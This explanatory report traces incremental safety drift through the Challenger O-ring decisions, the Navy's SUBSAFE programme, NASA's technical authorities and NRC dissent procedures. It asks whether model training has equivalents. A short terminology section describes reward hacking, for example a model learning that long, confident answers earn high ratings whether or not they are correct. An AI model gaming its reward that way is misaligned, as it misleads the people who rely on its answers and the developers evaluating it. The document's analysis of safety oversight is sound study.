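# Institutional remedies for gradual safety drift: their record, and whether model training has equivalents

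## What is incremental drift, and what have organisations done about it?

Incremental drift is the slow movement of an organisation's practice away from its original standard through small steps, each of which looked acceptable to the people who took it. Safety researchers have studied it mostly where people run hazardous technology under pressure to perform, as in spaceflight, shipping, oil and gas, and medicine. Such an organisation accepts a small risk, nothing bad happens, and it then adds another, so it rarely decides to take a large risk all at once. After accidents, organisations have tried four main remedies: an independent technical authority, formal dissent channels, the re-examination of accepted risks, and outside safety boards. Several of these organisations reformed and later slipped back. People who train AI models face a similar problem, since a model trained to score well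 can also move step by step away from what its designers wanted.

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decisions that led to it that year. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described how departures from the standard, repeated without disaster, came to count as normal, and she called this process the normalization of deviance.

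### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in steel segments that workers joined before launch. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded both from the burning motor. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also required in writing a fail-safe design, meaning that the mission could still end safely if a part failed. The original standard was therefore undamaged rings and a working backup.

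The problem appeared before the first flight. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times ignition pressure, and the joint bent open, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, judged it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to either.

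Vaughan described the history that followed as a repeating cycle of five steps: a signal of danger appears, NASA officially acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, the risk is officially accepted, and the shuttle flies. The problem lay in the review, where engineers compared the new evidence with what had been accepted in the previous cycle rather than with the original requirement.

The decisions of 1982 and 1983 follow these steps closely. After tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. In December they reclassified the joint as one whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. A Thiokol engineer supplied a justification for flying on one working ring, citing Thiokol's tests and the good record of the Titan rocket, whose joints had only one. On 28 March 1983 Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed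 a waiver, a formal permission to operate without meeting a requirement. The next shuttle flew a week later. Weeks told the Commission that he had signed because of a committee's 1980 review of the booster, so this acceptance relied on an earlier one. Several managers continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one of the O-rings by 0.053 inches, but nobody raised it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. When a ring eroded in flight again, in February 1984, Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inches had still held pressure. NASA agreed to fly on this margin of about five per cent, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The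 designers had asked whether gas would reach the rings, but the reviewers were now asking how much of a ring could burn before the joint leaked.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far, and gas blew past a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, that it might happen again on the next flight, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An eighteen-page briefing shrank to a single chart on its way to NASA headquarters. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, and cited the 1984 review as support. This is a very clear example of a baseline shift, in which current practice replaces the original standard as the point from which people measure later departures. The chart also relied on a backup that NASA had officially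 stopped counting on two years before.

The calculation then failed too. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and then eroded the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules stood until someone solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's. He testified that each time he checked whether the latest damage lay within NASA's "experience base", but each damaged ring then became part of that base. On the morning of Challenger's launch, the joint temperature was 31 degrees, 22 degrees below the lowest in the experience base. The night before, managers had looked for a link between temperature and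 damage only among the flights with damage, and saw none. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, compared with three incidents in the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above.

A commissioner suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had loosened as the erosion increased, and Mulloy agreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) looked back at the O-rings while investigating the loss of a second shuttle. It compared the experience base to an "elastic waistband" and called the first acceptance of damage the turning point.

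Accounts differ on how far anyone was to blame. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Presidential Commission, spoke of "a kind of Russian roulette". The Columbia board objected that a roulette player knows the gun may be loaded, whereas NASA's staff, judging one launch at a time, did not see the risk that way. Vaughan explains why in *System Effects*. The signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Some were weak, because they came from conditions that seemed unlikely to return, such as record cold in Florida. Eventually they became routine, and recurring damage looked like proof that the machine was behaving as predicted. She judged the accident to be "mistake, not misconduct". In a passage from her book quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that engineers and managers had together built a picture in which nothing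 was wrong.

Memos from 1985 complicate that picture a little. In July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and by December his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. Some engineers no longer considered the damage normal, but it remained acceptable under the official process. Vaughan's reading still seems a better guide to reform than blaming bad managers, because any replacements would have inherited the same cycle and everything already accepted under it.

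### Why practice moves towards the edge

Vaughan's cycle explains how a standard can move, but explains less well why it moves towards danger and so rarely back. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a general explanation, in which work has three boundaries: economic failure, a workload people will not bear, and unsafe operation. Within these boundaries people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. On their own, these variations would have no overall direction. But managers push for lower cost and workers find ways that take less effort, which drives practice away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

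People inside an organisation seldom notice that they are approaching the third boundary. A well-designed hazardous system has several layers of defence, so losing one has no visible effect, and the safety of one person's shortcut depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people responsible for cargo, passengers, scheduling and harbour design had each economised a little without seeing the whole system. Something similar happened in the shuttle's booster joints, where one defence was wearing away another. Before flight, technicians tested the seals with compressed air, and to be sure that the putty was not hiding a bad seal they raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the O-rings. At the lower pressures,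 NASA had found one damaged O-ring in the main booster joints in nine flights. After the increase, it found damaged rings on more than half of all flights. Both Thiokol and NASA knew that the test was damaging the putty.

Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter the pressure to cut costs and effort, but only for as long as the campaigns continued, because that pressure never stops. If he was right, a reform that an organisation carries out once and doesn't maintain should decay.

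*Rasmussen and practical drift* includes two of the serious objections to the whole idea of drift. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as accidents, and that investigators who start from an accident will always find some. Erik Hollnagel goes further and argues that variation in how people work is normally a drift towards success, because it is how they learn to handle what the rule-writers did not foresee. Both have a point, since a departure from the rules is poor evidence of danger by itself. The O-ring case is persuasive mainly because there were measurements and they got worse.

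Few cases have such measurements. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found 33 papers on high-risk industries that met their criteria, and they describe the literature as mostly conceptual. Production pressure and the absence of bad consequences recur in this literature, much as Vaughan and Rasmussen would expect, but mostly in accounts written after the outcome was known. Rasmussen's boundaries are also hard to locate in a working system. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) notes that many useful signals in software, such as effort or remaining margin, are shares of a whole whose parts keep changing, which makes it hard to tell a harmless trade-off from a build-up of risk.

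### Four remedies

An independent technical authority gives the decision to accept a risk, the fourth step of the cycle, to engineers outside a programme's budget and schedule chain. These engineers own the programme's technical requirements, and only they may grant exceptions. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, waived it and was responsible for the boosters' readiness to fly, in the same job. Under a technical authority, he would have needed a waiver from someone who had no launch date to meet. NASA had safety staff in 1986, but they held no such power, and the Presidential Commission noted with some surprise that nobody thought to invite one of them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

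A formal dissent channel obliges managers to record and answer a technical disagreement and, if necessary, pass it upward. It therefore works earlier in the cycle, on the acknowledgement and the review. Ray's memos went unanswered. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced his concern, Ebeling said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the backup was unreliable.

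Re-baselining, the opposite of a baseline shift, means re-examining every accepted risk against the original requirement, as if someone were requesting the exception for the first time. In February 1985 it would have barred NASA from citing the previous year's review. NASA would have had to ask whether it would let a new vehicle fly with seals that burned and a backup that might not hold, which is much harder to approve than one more flight like the last.

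An external safety board reviews an organisation's safety and reports to someone other than its managers. It can look at a whole series of launches, where an internal review takes up only one, and notice drift continuing from one to the next. NASA had an outside panel before both shuttle accidents. Vaughan found that the panel was independent but inspected only at long intervals, and that safety staff tended to hear of a problem only if engineers had already defined it as serious.

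### Success and relapse

A remedy succeeds when it changes decisions under pressure. Someone refuses a waiver, delays a launch or orders a redesign that would not otherwise have happened, and people still do so years later, when money is short and memories of the accident have faded. A new office or form is no evidence of success, and a run of safe operation is weak evidence, since the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger. Standards can still change under a successful remedy, because Hollnagel is surely right that some original requirements are wrong. But people change them openly, with the old requirement in front of them and an understanding of why the departure is safe, instead of letting them shift unnoticed.

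An organisation relapses when, after a reform, it again makes the kind of decision the reform was meant to stop. This can happen without an accident. At NASA, a relapse would mean accepting a recurring fault because the last flight survived it. The agency was again doing this with falling foam well before a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### Terms from model training

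In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. They call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as a second model's rating of an answer. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve what the designers want. For example, a model might learn that long, confident answers earn high ratings whether or not they are correct. As a precaution, developers often save a copy of the model, called the reference policy, and penalise the model during training for departing from it, usually with a term called the KL penalty.

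## Does an independent technical authority hold the line?

Under an independent technical authority, managers like Mulloy can no longer grant waivers themselves. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for organisations that managed dangerous technology well. One of its models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines from flooding, and the board urged NASA to create a similar authority. NASA did so, replaced the design within about two years, and began rearranging it again in 2026. The Navy's version has been much more stable, although it has had some alarming failures.

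### How SUBSAFE works

The submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off Cape Cod, with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, and that the spray had caused an electrical failure that shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the compressed-air lines needed to empty the ballast tanks. Later analysts have disputed this sequence, but the inquiry also exposed inadequate testing of the pipe joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, a senior Navy engineer, told Congress in 2003 that at this rate the submarine might have had more than 400 bad joints.

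The Navy set up SUBSAFE that December with a deliberately narrow purpose. The programme is meant to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep the sea out and that the crew can recover if water gets in. It therefore covers the pressure hull, the pipes and fittings that hold back sea water, and the systems a crew would use to reach the surface. It doesn't cover the reactor, which has its own authority, or how well the submarine performs its mission. Each submarine's documents mark the boundary of what SUBSAFE covers, so a worker can check whether a particular valve is inside it.

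Before a submarine may dive to its full depth, the Navy must certify the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything within the boundary. Each of these requires objective quality evidence, meaning a verifiable statement of fact based on an observation, measurement or test. For a steel hull fitting, this might include the foundry's strength tests on the batch of metal, markings that trace the fitting to that batch, a weld inspector's signed record and the result of a pressure test. The welder's reputation and the long service of similar fittings do not count. Sullivan said that without the evidence, the Navy has no basis for certification, however good the work was.

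The Navy's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to dive. The Presidential Commission found that NASA did the reverse on the eve of Challenger's launch, expecting Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe. The Navy's rule would also have weakened the case for flying on a single working O-ring, because that case relied on the Titan rocket's good record.

Certification can lapse. Anyone who opens up a certified system has to record what they disturbed and produce new evidence to recertify it before the submarine returns to full depth. Crews and shipyards also inspect certain parts on a fixed schedule, and the Navy can restrict the submarine's depth if an inspection is overdue.

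The Navy splits control of its submarine programmes among three groups. Programme managers run the budget and schedule and remain responsible for their submarines, including their safety. The technical authority, made up of engineers at the Naval Sea Systems Command, controls the requirements. If a shipyard fits a valve whose wall is slightly too thin, the programme manager cannot accept it alone. The engineers decide which responses are technically acceptable, perhaps replacing the valve now or keeping it for a year while the submarine operates at reduced depth, and the manager chooses among those based on cost and time. A separate safety and quality office checks that people have met the requirements and can hold up certification if they have not. NASA's later designs put less emphasis on this third group. That is a weakness, because engineers who only rule on waiver requests will not hear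 about departures for which nobody requested a waiver.

The safety and quality office runs two kinds of audit. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, auditors sample the work done on it and look for the evidence behind each item. Every year or two, they also check whether a shipyard or maintenance base follows SUBSAFE procedures. Most auditors come from other yards and bases, so they know the work and can expect to be audited themselves before long. Headquarters is also audited.

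People who do SUBSAFE work also take a yearly refresher course that covers the loss of Thresher and more recent failures. The Columbia board contrasted this with NASA, which had not used its own accidents to train new engineers and managers. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which is separate from SUBSAFE, had taught the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident to more than 5,000 people since 1996.

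### Where SUBSAFE has failed

No submarine certified under SUBSAFE has sunk, but the programme has missed many problems it should have caught. By the mid-1980s, about twenty years after the loss of Thresher, mistakes in SUBSAFE work were becoming more common, and a Navy review found that people had grown less disciplined about following the requirements. This was ordinary incremental drift inside the programme that was supposed to prevent it. To its credit, the Navy responded to these small failures by strengthening its audits and engineering reviews, without waiting to lose another submarine.

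A much worse case came to light in 2017 at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that cast steel parts for submarine hulls. Bradken had bought the foundry in 2008. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, had been altering strength and toughness test results so that failed steel appeared to pass. Federal prosecutors said the fraud began in 1985 and involved more than 240 batches of steel, a substantial share of what the foundry had made for the Navy. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to spend more on maintenance and on ensuring the affected submarines were safe.

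No audit caught this in three decades. It was discovered by a laboratory employee at the foundry, who noticed that someone had altered the test cards. On paper, the objective quality evidence for these castings was complete. An auditor who samples documents can find a missing signature, but finding a false number would have required testing the steel again or comparing the reports with the laboratory's original readings.

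Thomas told investigators that she had changed some results because she thought it "stupid" to require tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. She may have been right about the temperature. Under SUBSAFE, someone who disagrees with a requirement can ask the technical authority to change it, and the engineers responsible for the requirement can then check what else depends on it. Thomas in effect granted her own waivers for thirty years, and nobody who relied on the steel knew there was anything to review.

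Defective welds have twice raised similar doubts about inspection. In 2018 the Navy learned that BWX Technologies had made missile tubes with substandard welds for American and British submarines. The company's own inspections had missed the defects, which were found only after seven of the twelve tubes had reached the shipbuilder, Electric Boat. In 2024 the Newport News shipyard reported that some of its welders appeared to have knowingly departed from procedure on submarines and aircraft carriers. The yard had found the problem through its own quality checks, and the Navy judged the ships already in service safe to operate. Some of that work may have fallen outside the SUBSAFE boundary, but the same yard also builds the parts within it.

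The Tacoma and Newport News cases both came to light through people who worked directly with the metal. Neither involved a programme manager persuading the technical authority to relax a requirement to meet a schedule, which is the pressure the Navy designed the separation to withstand. SUBSAFE's record against that pressure looks good, although an outsider can see only the failures that became public. Independence lets an engineer refuse a bad part, but it is of little use if the paperwork wrongly describes the part as good.

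### NASA's versions

After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission recommended that NASA create a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that NASA had set up the office but had not given it that authority. Each human space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. Over the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power, and NASA handed some of its safety oversight to contractors. The board concluded that by the eve of the accident NASA once again had "a silent safety program".

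The board found that NASA and SUBSAFE both had clearly documented requirements, but that NASA waived its own more easily. A shuttle programme manager had to weigh cost, schedule and safety together, whereas the people running SUBSAFE faced little budget pressure. The board therefore recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would maintain the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also control the analysis of hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

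The power to decide what counts as an anomaly could well have mattered most. The shuttle's design requirements allowed no foam to strike its heat protection, but foam struck it on flight after flight, and programme managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between missions. An authority that acted only when those managers reported a serious problem would have been slow to step in.

NASA needed only a detailed plan for this reorganisation before it could resume flights, because the board expected the change itself to take longer. In *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2004), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing, committee staff observed that NASA had a poor record of carrying out recommendations that were not technical, and that its first plan contained little about the new authority. NASA had opened a safety centre at Langley, in Virginia, in July 2003. It described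 the centre as consistent with the board's recommendations, but withdrew the claim when the board publicly disagreed. The centre could investigate problems independently, which was useful, but it did not control the shuttle's requirements or decide on waivers.

The fuller version was in place around the time the shuttle returned to flight in 2005. NASA's chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to senior engineers through personal warrants. Each warrant holder was responsible for a system, such as the shuttle, or for an engineering discipline. They owned the technical standards in their area and ruled on any waiver. One person could not follow everything that happened to a shuttle, so warrant holders relied on trusted agents, engineers closer to the daily work who reviewed data and reported problems but did not make the decisions. NASA paid for this work with money that programme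 managers did not control.

This design did not last. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and under him the agency moved the authority into the management of its centres. By 2007 it had written the present Technical Authority arrangement into its project rules. There are now three authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine, each with a chief at headquarters. Engineering and safety authority passes through the centre directors to the engineers and safety officers assigned to each programme. To waive a requirement, a programme needs the agreement of the authority responsible for it. The programme manager then formally accepts the risk, and anyone whose life would be at risk must also consent.

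This change kept the most important part of the board's idea, since the people who judge a programme's risks still do not depend on its manager for orders or funding. It also gave safety and medical staff a standing they lacked in the 2005 design, which was built around engineers. But the authority now passes through centre directors, who need programmes to keep their centres busy. The board had wanted a single body to grant waivers, but NASA split that decision between the authority and the programme. A programme manager who disagrees with a technical authority may also proceed "at risk" while the dispute goes up both chains of command, as long as the next level of the authority knows. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, a submarine without its certification stays out of deep water until the matter is settled.

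An early test came in June 2006, while NASA was still making the change. At the readiness review for the second shuttle flight after Columbia, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed the launch because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could take shelter on the space station. The shuttle returned safely, but that is weak evidence that he was right. Every organisation, including the Navy, has someone at the top who can overrule its engineers. In 2006, though, the objection reached the administrator, who had to accept the risk in person and give reasons, whereas the most senior managers had not heard the engineers' objection before the Challenger launch in 1986.

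### The authorities in 2025 and 2026

*NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes the 2025 annual report of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created in 1968 after the Apollo 1 fire to review NASA. The panel set out four principles: a technical authority should be shielded from pressure over money and deadlines, hold every programme to the same standards, have enough resources, and keep the support of NASA's leaders. The panel doubted whether NASA could keep up effective oversight amid changes of leadership, staff losses and uncertain budgets, particularly as the agency relies more on spacecraft that companies own and operate.

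NASA lost 4,000 civil servants, or nearly 22 per cent, in 2025, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Of the agency's 36 major projects, 25 had reported effects from the losses. In February 2026, NASA announced plans to start hiring again. These figures cover the whole agency, so they do not show how many of the people who left had worked for the technical authorities, but the authorities draw on the same engineers as the rest of NASA.

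The White House had meanwhile proposed to shrink the authorities. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) put funding for engineering, safety and operations at $620.3 million, down from $1,088.3 million in 2024, with a further fall to $446.5 million the year after. An annotated copy quotes a plan to "consolidate" the agency's technical authority programme, with large cuts to the Langley centre and to the group that independently checks NASA's software. The annotator reads one line as cutting the programme from $196.1 million to $69.6 million, or by about 65 per cent. The wording leaves unclear whether NASA intended to merge the three authorities or only the offices that support them. If the authorities themselves merged, a programme that might now have to overcome three refusals would face only one.

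Congress rejected the overall reduction and kept NASA's 2026 funding roughly level. House Science Committee Democratic staff (2026) allege that NASA began carrying out the proposed budget in 2025 without approval, which the agency's leaders denied at the time. R&D World reported that the 2027 request would again cut the wider account for safety, security and mission services, from $3 billion to $2 billion.

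In May 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also changed who leads the engineering authority. *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter to staff, announced that the associate administrator, the agency's top civil servant, would also be its chief engineer. Amit Kshatriya now holds both posts, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*. This appears to mix roles in the way the Columbia board objected to. Isaacman argues that it does the opposite, because the directorates that run NASA's missions now report straight to the administrator, which leaves Kshatriya with no programmes to defend and free to give objective advice. He considers this closer to the board's conclusions.

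The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Kshatriya having given up authority over the programmes. In July, GAO still listed the associate administrator as the official who decides whether NASA's largest projects may move from one phase to the next. These are projects above $2 billion and some cheaper ones that carry crews. If the rule remains in force, the same person approves a project's progress and leads the engineers who might object. A dispute that Kshatriya cannot settle would go to Isaacman, to whom the programmes now report directly.

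Isaacman gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend ways to "align, integrate, and empower" the technical authorities while preserving the independence of each. He also asked Kshatriya to consider, but did not order, an additional authority to represent the people who operate spacecraft. In the same letter, Isaacman asked for a bias towards achieving NASA's goals with "rigorous impatience", an odd request to make of people whose job sometimes requires them to delay work. In October NASA named Christina Koch acting deputy chief engineer (Dodson, 2026, *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer*). Koch, an engineer who had flown around the Moon in April, was due to start on 1 November.

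Of the panel's principles, independence is still written into the rules, though it is harder to see at the top than it was a year earlier. Resources are clearly in trouble. The White House tries to cut the budget by a third or more each year, which makes it hard to refuse anybody, even if Congress keeps restoring the money.

### What independence costs

An independent authority slows work down, because a programme has to prepare evidence for people who do not share its deadline and then wait for their answer. But a deadline can also cut short the search for faults, as it did with Thresher's pipe joints. SUBSAFE limits the delay by covering only what could sink the submarine, and the Navy accepts ordinary commercial or military practice for much of the rest. It is difficult to tell how much the authorities delay NASA's work. GAO found that only two of the 18 major projects in development had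 reported new delays over the past year, totalling two months. This suggests that the authorities are not obstructing projects, though delays could be just as small if depleted authorities had stopped objecting.

Excessive caution is a more awkward problem. Engineers have an incentive to refuse waivers, because they will have to answer for any they approve before a disaster, while somebody else pays when they refuse a harmless one. The Navy's system weakens this incentive by asking engineers for a range of acceptable options, which makes them consider what could be done as well as what could go wrong. Removing requirements that serve no purpose also helps, because people may find a way around a rule they think is foolish and impossible to change. The falsified tests in Tacoma are an extreme example.

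Managers may also stop thinking about safety once someone else has the final say, sending every difficult question to the authority and treating its approval as the end of the matter. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator in 2003, had a similar concern about outsiders. According to the House Committee on Science, he was reluctant to let them approve the shuttle's return to flight because that might blur the message that NASA's managers were accountable. SUBSAFE deals with this problem fairly well. Its programme managers remain responsible for safety and have to supply the evidence, even when the authority agrees with them.

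Independent experts can lose touch with the work, and this drawback is the hardest to avoid. NASA saw a version of this when it handed shuttle tasks to contractors in the 1990s. It cut the inspections required of government staff from more than 40,000 to about 8,500, and its own engineers became less able to recognise faint signs of trouble. Some of the old inspections were surely pointless, but an engineer who no longer sees the hardware must judge it from other people's briefings. The Columbia board found that NASA had come to rely on presentation slides instead of proper technical analysis.

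Moving the experts closer to the programme brings back the original problem, since they come to share its assumptions and deadlines. Each arrangement described here is a compromise on how close they should be. The trusted agents of 2005 stayed near the work while the warrant holders kept away from it. The present system assigns engineers to programmes, but their centres pay them. Isaacman wants to bring astronauts and flight controllers into headquarters between missions, which could help, provided they do not spend that time judging the missions they hope to fly next. The Navy sends people from one shipyard to audit another, which may be the best of these solutions because the auditors know the work and have no stake in the particular vessel.

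All of this needs people and money. Engineers at a distance from a programme can make up for that distance by running their own tests, as the Langley centre does, or by checking software independently. The 2026 budget proposal would have cut both services heavily. The technical authorities could still have refused a waiver, but they would more often have had to rely on the programme's evidence alone.

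## Do formal dissent channels change decisions?

The falsified steel tests at Tacoma came to light only because a laboratory employee spoke up. A formal dissent channel is a way to make managers listen to such people. It can have three results, which are easy to confuse: someone files a concern, a manager answers it, and the decision changes. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes more about its dissent procedures than most agencies, staff rarely file concerns and managers answer nearly every one. But the agency's 2014 and 2018 reviews did not report how often the decision changed.

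### NASA's formal dissent

NASA defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. Anyone, however junior, may invoke it once the decision is made. An older NASA training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, gave examples of disagreements that do not qualify, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

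*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the formal dissent process at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. The dissenter first goes to someone in the relevant technical authority, such as a project's lead engineer, its safety officer or the centre's chief medical officer. The two sides agree on a record of their disagreement. Each then sets out the risks and consequences of the decision as it sees them, and together they identify the specific points in dispute. A dissenter who does not accept the resulting ruling can appeal to a higher level.

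An engineering dissent at Goddard can go up from the project's lead engineer through the branch, the division, the engineering directorate and the centre director. It then goes to NASA's chief engineer, the associate administrator and finally the Administrator. Amit Kshatriya now holds both the chief engineer's and the associate administrator's posts, so a dissent that follows this route is heard by one fewer person.

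NASA has also instructed its centres to document every formal dissent and report it at least two levels of management above the original decision. Each centre must keep a list of its dissents, showing the status of each and the level of management it has reached. These rules should make it harder for a warning to go unanswered, as Leon Ray's memos did before Challenger.

The technical authorities are supposed to look for people who disagree with a decision, help settle the matter informally, and guide the dissenter through the dissent process if that fails. This matters for a junior engineer, who might otherwise have to challenge a programme manager alone.

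But the procedure also calls for the dissenter to make a well-supported argument based on data. That can be hard when the dissenter's concern is that nobody has enough data, as it was for Thiokol's engineers on the eve of Challenger's launch.

Hyde and colleagues also warn against "churn", which includes threatening a formal dissent to delay a decision, or continuing to object after a ruling. In its most common form, a programme has accepted a technical risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody has filed a dissent that would force a resolution. If that is the usual pattern, a lot of serious disagreement at NASA never enters the formal process, and a small number of formal dissents would be poor evidence that engineers are content.

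### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

At the NRC, an employee who had an official role in writing or reviewing a draft can refuse to endorse it and explain why by filing a non-concurrence. Once the agency has taken a position, any employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion.

A non-concurrence begins with a form. According to NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Record for NCP-2013-010*, the employee writes the objection in the first part, the supervisor comments in the second, and the agency gives its evaluation and final position in the third. The manager responsible for the draft consults the people involved and answers the objection. The official due to sign the document reads the exchange and either signs or sends the draft back for more work. The form stays attached to the draft, so nobody further up can approve it without having the objection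 in front of them. The employee can also ask the agency to publish the form.

The weakness is that the people judging the objection wrote the document or will sign it. A differing professional opinion gets a more independent hearing. A panel, normally of three people who know the subject, studies the issue and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top career official, the executive director for operations.

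This more independent hearing comes later, though, and sometimes too late to matter. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. The panel found fault with the agency's reasoning on many points, but the approval appears to have stood. The NRC has historically aimed to finish these reviews in 135 working days, or about six months, so a 62-day permission would have run out long before the review was due.

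### How often does the outcome change?

NRC staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, according to NRC (2014). In the same period the agency issued 24 decisions on them, and one employee withdrew. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found 20 non-concurrence forms from the previous three years, but the auditors suspected that there were more because nobody had kept a complete record. Staff now use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, at an agency that makes thousands of decisions.

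These figures cover filing and answering, but the evidence on the third result is mostly opinion. When the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed a differing professional opinion and still worked there, nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. Those answers are encouraging, but "added value" could mean anything from a reversal to a better-written justification. The survey also excluded people who had filed and since left the agency.

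*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that the agency start tracking which cases "made a positive difference". Senior managers and staff largely agreed that the NRC would keep both dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving people a formal hearing. That is a good reason to have them, but a hearing alone doesn't stop incremental drift, which continues if every objection gets a courteous, well-documented answer and the next launch or licence goes ahead as before.

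The people involved do not always agree on what counts as success. In the 2010 audit, some people who had filed non-concurrences defined success as management considering their view, while some officials who signed the documents thought it was enough that someone had filed one. Eight years later, Harrison found a similar split. People who filed were mainly worried about whether the procedures worked, and those who decided cases about how much time the procedures took.

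Other agencies seem to know no more about whether their dissent channels change decisions. Harrison noted that NASA measured its dissent process only through questions in staff surveys, although NASA's training presentation mentions numerous dissents that led to improvements. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of federal dissent channels by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public cases in which one had changed a policy or caused serious reconsideration.

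Even a proper count of decisions changed by formal dissent would miss some of the channel's effect, because some managers will settle a dispute early when they know the employee could file, and those changes never appear in the records. Dissenters are also sometimes wrong, so a channel that reversed every decision would be a bad one. The most useful figure would be how often dissenters who later proved right changed the decision in time, but that is hard to know before an accident.

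### Fear of retaliation

A dissent channel cannot change decisions if people are afraid to use it. In the NRC's 2014 figures, only 15 per cent of staff said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion, but 18 per cent worried that filing one could affect their career, and another 46 per cent were unsure. Little more than a third were confident that it would not harm them.

The actual rate of retaliation is harder to establish. In 2010 some people who had filed non-concurrences told the inspector general's auditors that their performance ratings had suffered as a result. The auditors compared the available appraisals from before and after each filing and found three cases where the rating had fallen, but nothing in those appraisals connected the lower rating with the filing. This is weak evidence against retaliation, because a manager who was retaliating would be unlikely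 to say so in an appraisal.

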